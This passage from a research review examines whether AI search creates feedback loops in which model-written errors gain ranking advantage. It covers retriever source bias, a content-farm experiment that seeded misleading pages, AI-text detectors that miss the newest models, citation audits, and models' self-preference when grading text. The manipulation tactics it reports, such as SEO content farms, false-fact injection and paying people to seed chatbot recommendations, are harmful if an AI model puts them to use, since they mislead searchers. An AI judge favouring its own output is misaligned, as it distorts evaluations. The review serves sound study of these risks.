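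*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a less reassuring threshold for groups whose members treat each other's beliefs as evidence and so count the same evidence twice. False beliefs can lock in permanently if members trust each other enough for the beliefs to strengthen as they circulate. In a group of 100 people and one AI system, this happens if the people and the AI each give the other's reported beliefs more than a tenth of their full weight. A source that everybody consults can therefore make a loop strong even when each link is weak. The paper doesn't model opposing forces, so it leaves open how far they would prevent this.

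Only one of these models comes with estimates of where the world stands. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats bodies of text and AI models as two populations that infect each other, as mosquitoes and people do with malaria. The counterpart of loop gain is the reproduction number

R₀ = √( β_D·β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)·(γ_M + μ_M)) )

The two β terms are the monthly rates at which models contaminate text and text contaminates models. The γ terms are the clean-up rates, and the μ terms are the rates at which old text and old models drop out of use. Wang's optimistic, baseline and pessimistic scenarios give R₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, all above the threshold of one. But the model covers retraining, not search, the contamination rate for text rests on six data points, and Wang calls the scenarios illustrative. In the optimistic scenario, raising the monthly clean-up rate for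 text from 0.20 to 0.25 brings R₀ just below one.

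## Whether search ranking filters out model-written pages or favours them

A search engine controls the ranking advantage a in the calculation above, and a must exceed one before a loop can run away. Researchers have measured something close to a, but mostly for model-written pages in general, not specifically for pages that contain errors. The results depend on the ranking method, how its developers trained it, and what the pages contain.

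### Three ways to rank a page

The oldest ranking method in wide use matches the words in a query to the words on a page. Its standard version, BM25, raises a page's score for every query word it contains. Rare words add more than common ones, and each repetition adds less than the last. BM25 also lowers the scores of long pages, because they contain more words of every kind. A search for "Tabulon 5 version 4 dates" would favour a changelog with those exact words and miss a page about "timestamps in older files".

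Dense retrieval can match a query to a page that words the same idea differently. A neural network turns each page into a list of several hundred numbers, does the same to the query, and scores the page by how closely the two lists match. Developers usually train the network on relevance labels, which record the passages that people marked as relevant to a query. Training raises the score of the marked passage and lowers the scores of others. The labels usually come from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search questions.

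Re-ranking adds a slower step to search. BM25 or a dense retriever first narrows millions of pages to perhaps a hundred, then a larger model reads the query alongside each candidate and reorders the list. The re-ranker may be a small specialised network or a general language model following a prompt. BM25 does not assess whether a page is true. A large re-ranker might detect a false claim, but only if its training covered the subject.

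### How retrievers came to favour model-written text

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, coined the term source bias for a search system's tendency to rank model-written text above human-written text with the same content. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia documents, then put both versions in the same pool. People who compared 50 pairs from each collection judged the versions equally relevant at least 98% of the time.

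All four dense retrievers in the test put the rewritten version first more often. One of them, ANCE, ranked the correct human-written abstract first for 15.3% of the scientific queries and the rewritten version first for 24.7%. Since the pool held equal numbers of each, the rewritten versions had a ranking advantage of roughly 1.6. This ratio ranged from about 1.1 to 1.7 across the four retrievers and both collections. BM25 slightly favoured the human versions, with a ratio of about 0.8. The re-rankers favoured the rewritten versions most. When monoT5 reordered BM25's top hundred abstracts, it put the human version first for 19.7% of queries and the rewritten version first for 39.7%. The gap narrowed further down the list, so it matters most to an agent that opens only the top result.

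Dai and colleagues suspected that the text itself was the cause. Model-written passages have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict their words, and dense retrievers are built on language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) extended this idea, arguing that such retrievers overrate low-perplexity documents.

Two papers from 2026 point to the relevance labels instead. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) noticed that all four original retrievers were trained on MS MARCO. They therefore tested retrievers trained on text without human relevance labels, and found no uniform preference. Contriever ranked the human version first more often on both collections. E5 favoured the rewritten scientific abstracts (20.3% against 5.3%) but the human-written Wikipedia documents (33.2% against 19.7%).

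Training on MS MARCO then reversed Contriever's preference on both collections. Xion and Nejdl call this effect consistent, which is a little too strong. E5's extreme lean towards rewritten abstracts shrank after the training, and one other retriever still put human-written Wikipedia documents first slightly more often. But the training data had a large effect. When Contriever trained on the human-written Wikipedia collection, it put the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the rewritten one first for 14.6%. When it trained on Llama 2's rewriting of that collection, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. This suggests a second, slower loop, in which a search company retrains its ranker on a web with more and more model-written text, and the ranking advantage of such text grows.

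Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation using each retriever's own perplexity scores. If it were right, the version that was more predictable to a retriever should usually have ranked higher with that retriever. This happened about half the time, and for Contriever on the scientific abstracts only 42% of the time.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text in all 70 retriever-collection pairs, and 61 of those differences were statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. After Huang and colleagues trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, the three favoured model-written text in 38 of 42 pairs.

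Their explanation is that retrievers learn more than relevance from the training labels. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection, and model-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever that learns to favour these traits will therefore also favour model-written text. In the retrievers' internal representations, the average shift from a human passage to its model-rewritten version pointed in much the same direction as the average shift from an unmarked passage to a marked one.

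Huang and colleagues tested this by removing that direction from every page's list of numbers, which cut the preference to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever. They also trained a retriever to tell marked passages, which look alike, apart from one another. This cut the preference by about three-quarters compared with the standard method but lowered search quality somewhat. Perplexity on its own barely correlated with the scores (−0.02 to −0.03). The researchers call relevance labels a plausible contributor but not the sole cause, because changing the training passages also changes how hard the task is.

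Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, found that passages labelled as relevant tend to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while annotators often leave niche, fragmentary or highly technical passages unjudged. Trained retrievers learn this bias and apply it whatever the query, so the neglected kinds of document are harder to find even when they hold the answer. The effect was weaker and less consistent in BM25. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports related biases towards short texts, terms that appear early, and literal matches, which can outrank factual evidence. These biases would tend to favour the Tabulon upgrade guide over the changelog where the fact is buried.

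The bias did not appear in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), where a language model that rated documents for relevance scored rewritten versions no higher than the originals. A search engine that re-ranks pages with a general language model might therefore avoid some of the bias that monoT5 showed, although rating relevance and ranking pages are different tasks.

Keyword rankers such as BM25 will tend to favour model-written pages when agents do the searching, because agents write their own queries. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other keyword rankers with one set of queries written by people and another rephrased by GPT-4. The rankers favoured human documents for the human queries and documents rewritten by Llama 3 for the rephrased ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that keyword rankers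 have no built-in source bias and reward pages whose mix of words resembles the query's. The effect appeared even though different models wrote the queries and the documents. In a same-model loop, one model writes both, so the match could be closer still.

### A pool that fills with generated pages

All these tests compare paired texts with the same content. The experiment by Yu and colleagues at Naver is closer to the web, where new pages on a topic appear alongside old ones and differ from them in content.

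The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and used Google's search to collect ten web pages for each, so the original pages already ranked above most of the web. To simulate a cheap content farm, they prompted GPT-5-nano to act as a search optimisation specialist and write 20 polished pages per question, using distinctive keywords from the originals. Each page merged a random selection of the ten. The researchers added one generated page per question in each of 20 rounds, which raised the generated share of the pool from zero to two-thirds. BM25 or a GPT-5-nano re-ranker picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from those.

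In a separate run, the added pages were deliberately misleading. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait drafts without seeing the originals, and a later step replaced facts in the drafts with plausible but false ones.

The exposure formula from the calculation above can be rearranged to give the ranking advantage as an odds ratio:

a = [e / (1 − e)] / [x / (1 − x)]

Here x is the generated pages' share of the pool and e is their share of the top ten. The table applies this to the figures from Yu and colleagues, with a in brackets.

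| Generated share of pool | Polished pages in top ten, BM25 | Polished pages in top ten, GPT-5-nano | Misleading pages in top ten, BM25 | Misleading pages in top ten, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% (1.5) | 45% (1.6) | 14% (0.3) | 0.02% (below 0.001) |
| 50% | 68% (2.1) | 76% (3.2) | 24% (0.3) | 0.01% (below 0.001) |
| 67% | 81% (2.1) | 80% (2.0) | 19% (0.1) | 0.09% (below 0.001) |

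A polished page was about 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely as an original to reach BM25's top ten. Yu and colleagues write that the GPT-5-nano ranker favoured polished pages more than BM25 did throughout, but their figures show it favouring them slightly less in the last round.

The pool was probably too small to show the full preference for generated pages. When generated pages made up a third of it, there were only 15 pages per question, so at least five of the ten originals had to appear in the top ten and *a* couldn't exceed 2. A real search engine picks ten results out of thousands, so the same preference could produce a much larger advantage.

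The model that wrote the answers, GPT-5-nano, also favoured generated pages when choosing what to cite. Under BM25 in the final round, these pages made up 81% of what it read but received 87% of its citations. By the same odds calculation, it was about 1.6 times as likely to cite a polished page as an original one from the same results. This may be partly because it had written the polished pages itself.

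Another part may be the polished pages' higher accuracy. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked every page against the known answers and passed 66.8% of the polished pages, compared with 51.7% of the originals. This helps explain why the answers stayed about 68 to 70% correct. A ranker that scored pages only on accuracy would also have favoured the polished pages, so the figure of about 2 reflects polish, keywords and accuracy together.

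Both rankers filtered out misleading pages to some degree, though this may not mean they selected for truth. GPT-5-nano let almost none through. Under BM25, misleading pages made up 14 to 24% of the top ten, well below their share of the pool, and the answering model cited them in at most 0.5% of cases. Accuracy under BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%.

But BM25 can't detect falsehood, so it probably ranked these pages low because GPT-5-nano wrote them without the originals' keywords, which it had used in every polished page. The GPT-5-nano ranker may have marked them down because they conflicted with what it learned in training, because they contradicted the other pages, or because they read like clickbait. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Also, 38.4% of the misleading pages still passed the check against the known answers, so the pool wasn't wholly false.

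The pages that matter most for a self-reinforcing loop are fluent and well organised but contain unintentional errors, and neither pool was built to represent them. The nearest match is the one-third of polished pages that failed the check. If these reached the top ten as often as the correct polished pages did, the ranking was rewarding polish regardless of truth; if they reached it less often, the ranking was filtering out errors. Yu and colleagues report a single exposure figure for all the polished pages, but their code is public, so someone could make this comparison with little effort.

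Their experiment also has no feedback loop, because GPT-5-nano's answers never went back into the pool, unlike the answers in *Spiral of Silence*, an earlier simulation they cite. The generated share grew because the researchers added pages on a schedule. The results therefore cover only the step from the pool to the reader.

### What gets past the filters on a live search engine

Besides running a ranking model, commercial search engines fight spam and can use other signals, such as a site's history and the links to it. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, but they can look at the search results.

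For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries, taken from the titles of wikiHow articles, between February and August 2025. They classified 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results by running a detector on 15 pages from each. Language models had written most of the prose on 13.6% of these sites. Those sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for the others, and appeared about as often (6.1 links per site against 6.0). An earlier, smaller study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), found no statistically significant evidence that Bing ranked model-written sites lower.

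A difference of one place in the rankings does almost nothing to slow the loop. But both studies cover only sites that made it into the top 20. Suppose Bing's filters removed nine in ten model-written sites and left the rest alone. The remaining sites would then rank about as well as everybody else, as He and Govindan found. Ruling this out would require knowing what share of the pages Bing could have returned were model-written, and nobody outside the company knows that. The evidence shows that many model-written sites reach the top 20 and rank only slightly lower once there, but not how many Bing keeps out. AI search tools also cite some of these sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that such tools cite, lists several domains where every cited page it checked was AI-generated.

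He and Govindan also found reasons to doubt that a site's history is a reliable guide. About two-thirds of the model-written sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. A third of those looked repurposed, because their domains had been nearly empty or inactive before ChatGPT appeared. One used to belong to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and now hosts generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. If a search engine favours old domains, site owners can gain that advantage by buying one. He and Govindan also found 32 near-identical model-written sites that carried no advertising and linked to sites in a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. Those 32 sites seem to exist to influence rankings, whether or not anyone reads them.

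Filtering by authorship is also becoming harder. The cheap detector in *DeGenTWeb* worked well on text from models up to mid-2025. But when He and Govindan built test sites with models released in 2026, it caught none of the sites made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several others. Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small trial, but He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the cheap one.

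Yu and colleagues consider language-model re-rankers too compute-intensive to rely on alone at large scale. They propose lightweight filters that flag fluent pages with few attributions before they enter the index. Such a filter might have the same problem as the low-compute detector, since the newest models' text scores much like human text. It would also miss any model error that a person had rewritten in their own words.

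### Truth, polish and the expected answer

In the worked model, a runaway loop needed a ranking advantage specific to the wrong answer, and a recent finding suggests a candidate.

In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) examined whether dense retrievers select pages that answer the question or pages that contain the answer their underlying language model already favours. They tested eight retrievers on simple facts, each linking a subject to an answer. For each fact, they measured how strongly the language model favoured the recorded answer over an alternative when it was shown no page. They then used the retriever to score two sentences that were identical except for the answer. The more strongly the model favoured an answer, the higher the retriever tended to score the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

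In a harder version, one sentence stated the right relationship with the alternative answer, and the other stated a different relationship with the expected answer. For a query about where somebody was born, the choice might be between "born in Lyon" and "worked in Paris", if the model's expected answer is Paris. Again, the stronger the expectation, the more the score shifted towards the sentence with the expected answer, even though it didn't address the question, but the correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30.

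In this test the expected answer was the one recorded in the database, so the bias generally favoured the accurate sentence and would have looked like a preference for truth. Where the model's expected answer is wrong or out of date, the same bias should favour the false page, although Avigad and colleagues didn't test that directly. If a search engine's retriever is built on a language model that shares the agents' tendency to predict that Tabulon 5 opens old files, the false guide would get a boost that an equally polished correction wouldn't, and that advantage can push the loop gain above one.

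The size of that boost on real pages is unknown. The test used single template sentences, and even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. Many search engines also combine several rankers, and including BM25 would weaken the effect because it scores matching words, not how expected an answer is.

Ranking therefore favours polished pages fairly dependably, but accurate ones only under certain conditions. When a question is well covered, accurate pages tend to share the query's vocabulary, a capable re-ranker may have enough knowledge to reject nonsense, and the answer a retriever is biased towards is usually right. Ranking should filter out errors well in these cases, and GPT-5-nano's near-total exclusion of misleading pages is probably a fair example. When the only good source is one technical line and no model has learned the fact, ranking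 has little to go on except fluency, directness and its own bias towards a particular answer. Whether the model's mistakes gain an advantage over its correct answers depends on how often search engines and agents are biased towards the same wrong answer, which nobody has measured on a live engine.

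## How much model-written text is published, and how much of it AI search cites

Yu and colleagues chose the share of model-written text in their experiment's pool, but researchers have to estimate that share on the live web. Estimates for 2026 range from 10% to 50%.

### How much of the web models have written

The high figure covers only new articles. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The firm ran each article through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) and counted it as model-written if a detector attributed most of the text to AI or to AI assistance. GPTZero gives each article a single label, so Graphite counted both "AI" and "Mixed" as model-written.

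Averaged over the detectors, the model-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

The detectors made few mistakes in Graphite's own tests. They wrongly flagged as model-written 1.4 to 1.8% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT existed, which people almost certainly wrote. On 6,000 articles that GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote on request, each detector missed 2% or fewer on average. But Graphite didn't test model drafts that a person had edited, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and model writing.

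Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a harder test of AI-text detectors for *Synthetic Sources?*, their audit of AI search. They took 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. Pangram classified about 31% of the articles as human-written and GPTZero about 30%, although both had detected all 200 articles that the researchers generated themselves. Nobody confirmed that models wrote all 105 articles. If they did, detectors miss far more AI-written text on real sites than in Graphite's tests, and the estimate of half is too low.

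The lower estimates cover old pages as well as new ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026. Its statistical model corrects the detectors' raw counts for false alarms, using pages older than ChatGPT to estimate their rate, and for missed model-written text, using labelled test sets. In the latest snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

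Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found that AI had probably written or substantially edited 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Pew and *The uneven rise* both used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector (*The uneven rise* added a second detector for English), yet their figures for English differ by a factor of three. Pew didn't correct for the detector's errors, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Open Pangram would have to miss about 70% of model-written pages. The definitions also differ, since *The uneven rise* counts any page with model-generated or model-revised text and excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, Pew's figure was over a third, which is much closer to Graphite's.

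The trends are harder to reconcile. If models keep writing half of all new pages, their share of all pages should rise towards 50% ever more slowly. But according to *The uneven rise*, the increase has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. This could be compatible with Graphite's plateau in new articles if new pages are replacing old ones faster, if models are writing more of the pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product listings and business home pages, or if site owners are using models to revise old text.

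For a search loop, where model-written text appears matters as much as how much there is. In August 2026, the model-written share was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It was also lower on better-connected sites. *The uneven rise* sorts domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. The share was 27.5% among the least connected nine-tenths of domains and 11.6% among the few hundred best connected, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

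PageRank can be read as the share of time that a person clicking links at random would spend on each site. Averaged over all the snapshots, the top group has about 4% of pages but 30% of that time. Weighting groups by time instead of page count gives a model-written share of roughly 15 to 21%, depending on the middle groups. This is only a crude guide to what search engines show, because links are one of many signals they use. Still, it suggests that the unweighted total overstates how much model-written text a typical searcher sees.

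### Content farms, newspapers and agents

Some of this text comes from content farms, sites that publish cheaply produced text in bulk to earn advertising money or influence rankings. *Synthetic Sources?* cites a count of 2,089 undisclosed AI-generated news websites by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The count includes only the sites NewsGuard had found, so it can't give their share of all news sites. The best figure for a share is still the 13.6% that He and Govindan found among the sites in Bing's how-to results.

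Established publishers use models too, but less. In *The uneven rise*, Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

These estimates reveal very little about text that agents publish by themselves, which matters more for the loop because no person reads it first. A detector classifies a page by its words, so the result is the same whether an agent posted them or a person pasted them in. Graphite's sample also contains only articles and lists written as articles, so it excludes code repositories, documentation and forum threads, where agents could easily post unaided. *The uneven rise* covers any page with enough text, which may include some documentation and posts, but it breaks the results down by language, links and domain ending, not by type of page. If an agent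 rewrote Tabulon's documentation and introduced the false claim about dates, neither study would show that an agent had done it.

The closest thing to a count of model-written posts comes from an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, in which Pangram flagged 61 (12%) of the 520 Reddit pages cited by AI search tools as model-written. Bots may have written those pages, or people may have asked a chatbot to tidy up their own posts. The evidence on motives is anecdotal. Axios reports that companies publish lists ranking their own products first and pay Reddit users to promote them, hoping chatbots will repeat the recommendation, but it doesn't estimate how many such pages exist.

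### Two audits of what AI search cites

Two audits of ChatGPT's citations differ by a factor of five or six in their estimates of the share that is model-written. This share should still be easier to measure than the model-written share of the web, because AI search tools list their sources.

Allaham and Diakopoulos used 712 questions that people had asked AI systems, 257 about health, 175 about politics and 280 about the environment. They used a script to enter each question into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collect the 26,266 pages cited. They could retrieve the text of 19,154 pages, and Pangram rated 16% of those as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

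For their simulations, Druck and Smith collected ChatGPT's sources, mostly from questions that compare products, businesses or places. By their count, 38.9% of the sources were model-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

| | *Synthetic Sources?* | Druck and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health, politics and the environment | Mostly "which is best?" comparisons, often derived from popular search terms |
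| Detector | Pangram | GPTZero |
| Labels that count as model-written | "Highly likely AI" and "Likely AI" | "AI" and "Mixed" |
| ChatGPT's share | 7.3% | 38.9% in January, 42.7% in June |

Part of the gap arises because the 7.3% for ChatGPT is the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't retrieve and so couldn't check. If they retrieved the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the whole set (73%), the share among the pages they checked was about 10%. If Pangram also missed 31% of model-written pages, as it may have done on the journalists' seven sites, the true figure would be nearer 15%. The percentages for the other three engines don't quite match the published counts either, so small differences between engines mean little, but Copilot's lead is too large to be explained by these mismatches.

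The choice of detector probably explains little. On those seven sites, after the researchers had sorted the mixed cases into one class or the other, Pangram flagged 72 of the 105 articles and GPTZero flagged 73, although they disagreed about 19. Druck and Smith's inclusion of "Mixed" matters a little more. GPTZero gave that label to 6.4% of Graphite's sample of web articles. If it were about as common among ChatGPT's sources, dropping it would lower 38.9% to roughly 33%. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that Pangram called "possibly AI", but those made up only 1.4% of the total.

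The largest identifiable difference between the audits is the type of question. In January, Druck and Smith found that 41.1% of the sources were model-written for questions comparing named things, but only 20.6% for general questions such as how to improve a personal brand. The comparisons supplied nearly nine-tenths of the sources, so they largely determine the overall figure. On general questions, the gap between the audits shrinks from 39% against 7% to roughly 21% against 10 to 15%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the subjects, since government agencies and scientific journals publish on health, politics and the environment but not on personal branding.

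Neither set of questions is a random sample of what people ask, and Druck and Smith also dropped questions for which ChatGPT didn't search the web. Both audits depend on what counts as a citation, which evidently varies. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted an average of 14.7 sources per ChatGPT answer, whereas Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, counted 6.9. Putting both sets of questions to the same engine in the same week and running one detector on the results could resolve most of the disagreement between the audits.

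In its count of new articles, Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their output of model-written articles because these perform poorly in search. It cites a separate study showing that they "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". A few months later, two of the researchers who did that count found that about two-fifths of ChatGPT's sources were model-written. The studies may have used different questions, but the later result weakens Graphite's explanation for the plateau.

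### Whether citation favours model-written pages

Comparing model-written pages' share of AI search citations with their share of published pages gives a rough idea of their advantage on the live web. The calculation uses the same odds ratio as before, with the citation share in place of the share of search results. The result depends heavily on which estimates are used.

| Share of citations | Share of the web | Implied advantage |
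|---|---|---|
| 42.7% (ChatGPT, mostly comparison questions) | 32.8% (English-only pages) | 1.5 |
| 42.7% (ChatGPT, mostly comparison questions) | 49.9% (new English articles) | 0.7 |
| 16% (four engines, public-interest questions) | 32.8% (English-only pages) | 0.4 |

Some results are above one and others below, so these data can't settle whether AI search favours model-written pages overall. They are also a poor measure of that preference, because an engine chooses among pages on one topic, not among all pages in English. If models had written 70% of the pages comparing budget headphones and 5% of the pages on tax law, an engine that ignored authorship would cite very different shares of model-written pages on the two topics, and its average would depend on which topic people asked about more.

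Citation counts also don't show how much an answer used a page, since it can cite the page in passing or take most of its content from it. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this with a score from 0 to 1 that rises when an answer cites a page repeatedly, cites it early, draws on it in many paragraphs and shares its wording. The average score for pages that ChatGPT cited was 0.27, against about 0.06 for Google's AI answers and Perplexity, which cite more pages. A model-written page among seven sources in ChatGPT may therefore affect the answer much more than one among sixteen in Perplexity. However, the score can't establish that a page influenced an answer, because an answer can resemble a page it didn't draw on.

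Pages in the top quarter by score averaged 1,943 words and more than ten headings, against 170 words and fewer than one heading in the bottom quarter. Pages with definitions, numbers or comparisons also scored higher. Zhang and colleagues didn't check who wrote the pages, and these features may simply be common on good pages. But a model can produce them on request, so a content farm could imitate high-scoring pages at almost no cost.

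### Where human-written sources hold their place

Official sites and reference works supply a large part of what AI search cites. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 25 domains received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia ranked first, with 3.6% of all citations, and Pangram flagged as model-written only 15 of the 1,180 Wikipedia pages it checked. Government sites received a third of the citations to the top 25 domains. Nearly half of those government citations went to PubMed and PubMed Central, which are run by the US government but mainly hold abstracts and papers by independent researchers. The top 25 domains accounted for only 2.9% of the model-written pages the engines cited.

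Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration with 602 questions they designed on subjects including technology, finance, healthcare and local services. Official, news and specialist sites together received 87.5% of ChatGPT's citations, 87.3% of Google's and 79.1% of Perplexity's. News sites alone received 31% of ChatGPT's, though Allaham and Diakopoulos found few news outlets among their top 25. The difference may be because news citations are spread over many outlets, or because news was one of Zhang and colleagues' subjects. Encyclopedias had the highest average influence score of any type of site, at 0.21, compared with 0.07 for news.

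However, a site's type doesn't guarantee that people wrote its pages. Pangram flagged 35 of the 78 *Times of India* pages that the engines cited, and 11 of 77 on earth.gov, a US government site. An expert may have checked the flagged government pages or used a model only to improve the wording. The audit didn't assess the flagged pages' accuracy. An official page's reliability depends on the institution's checking, which a detector can't measure.

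Most model-written sources come from sites that the engines rarely cite. About 59% of all domains in the audit appeared only once. For 22 of the 35 domains with the most pages flagged as model-written, every cited page that the researchers could read was flagged. Those 22 domains supplied about 15% of all model-written sources. One of them, Factually, describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and warns readers that "accuracy is hard". For questions about politics, Copilot cited Factually more than any other domain with model-written pages.

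AI search cites a larger share of model-written pages on questions that no institution has a duty to answer. Flagged pages made up 16.3% of all cited sources on health, 13.3% on the environment and 11.1% on politics. (These shares are too low because the totals include pages that nobody could check.) For Druck and Smith's comparisons of products and places, the share had reached 45.8% by June 2026. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes advice on vaccines, but no comparable body ranks restaurants in San Francisco, and companies have a commercial reason to fill that gap with model-written lists.

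Neither audit recorded whether a good human-written page was available when an engine cited a model-written one, so it is unclear whether the engine passed over a better source or found nothing else, as it might in a data void. The audits also didn't focus on obscure questions like the one about Tabulon. The nearest evidence is about well-documented subjects instead, where the engines use official pages heavily.

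The choice of engine also changes which human sources appear. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, used an index of AI answers from the marketing-data company Ahrefs and found that video and community sites received a median 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with 0.6 to 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The data come from one company, and nobody else has checked the analysis. If it is right, an audit of ChatGPT is a poor guide to Google's answers, and text detectors will miss a good part of what Google cites because they can't analyze video.

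### Which model wrote the pages

None of these audits identifies pages written by the same model that later cited them. The researchers used Pangram and GPTZero to sort text into human, AI and mixed, without identifying the model. Druck and Smith say they can't tell which of ChatGPT's sources ChatGPT wrote. So the share of an agent's sources that carry its own model's answers, on which the dispute depends, remains unknown.

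If detectors caught all model-written text, the model-written share would be an upper limit on the self-authored share, so at most 42.7% of ChatGPT's sources in Druck and Smith's June sample could be self-authored. The self-authored share would be lower if other companies' models or older OpenAI models wrote some of those sources. An article that an OpenAI model wrote in 2024 is not strictly self-authored for a model released in 2026, although the two may well share some mistakes. The limit doesn't cover a model's answers that people have rewritten in their own words.

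Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the sources that Pangram had flagged and found no statement that the publisher had used AI. Druck and Smith suggest comparing a cited page with the model's answer to the same question, but a match could also mean that both are right, or that the model learned the answer from the page. Matches on false answers would be more informative. A researcher could collect the mistakes that one model makes without web access, then check whether they appear in the pages it cites more often than other models' mistakes do.

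The companies that run these models are better placed to do this. Where its privacy commitments allow, a developer that keeps its model's outputs could search them for passages that also appear on cited pages. The search would find only text published almost unchanged, so it would give a lower limit to compare with the upper one.

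## Whether a model leans on pages it wrote itself

Even a small share of self-written pages could matter if a model gives them more weight than other pages. There is clear evidence of this tendency, called self-preference, when models grade writing. The evidence is much less consistent when they answer questions from what they read, as they do in a retrieval loop.

### Models as judges of their own writing

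Developers often use one language model to grade text from others because this is quicker and cheaper than asking people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether a model used this way favours its own text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw pairs of unlabelled summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and picked the one it judged better.

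All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. Better writing can't fully explain this. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of beating Llama 2's because they are better. Llama 2 should give its own a 30% chance, so that the two figures add up to 100%. For every pair of models the total was above 100%, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries.

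GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models that recognised it best also preferred it most. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it. The judgments were also noisy. Swapping the order of the two summaries being compared reversed GPT-3.5's choice 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

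In later work, models' preference for their own text looks smaller and less regular. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews this work and reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between those and human-written ones. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was to everybody, and how much each model liked model-written text in general, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The uncertainty range, −0.8 to 4.6 points, includes zero.

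Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI search describes brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, though the data are public. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. If the result holds for newer ones, most of the advantage of model-written text comes from a preference that models share. That preference would help accurate model-written pages as much as false ones, so it couldn't push the loop gain above one by itself.

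### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested models as readers and found no significant self-preference, which supports the reassuring side. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B reword 1,000 human-written passages from each of two question collections without changing the content. They also made false versions of every passage by replacing the right answer with a wrong one.

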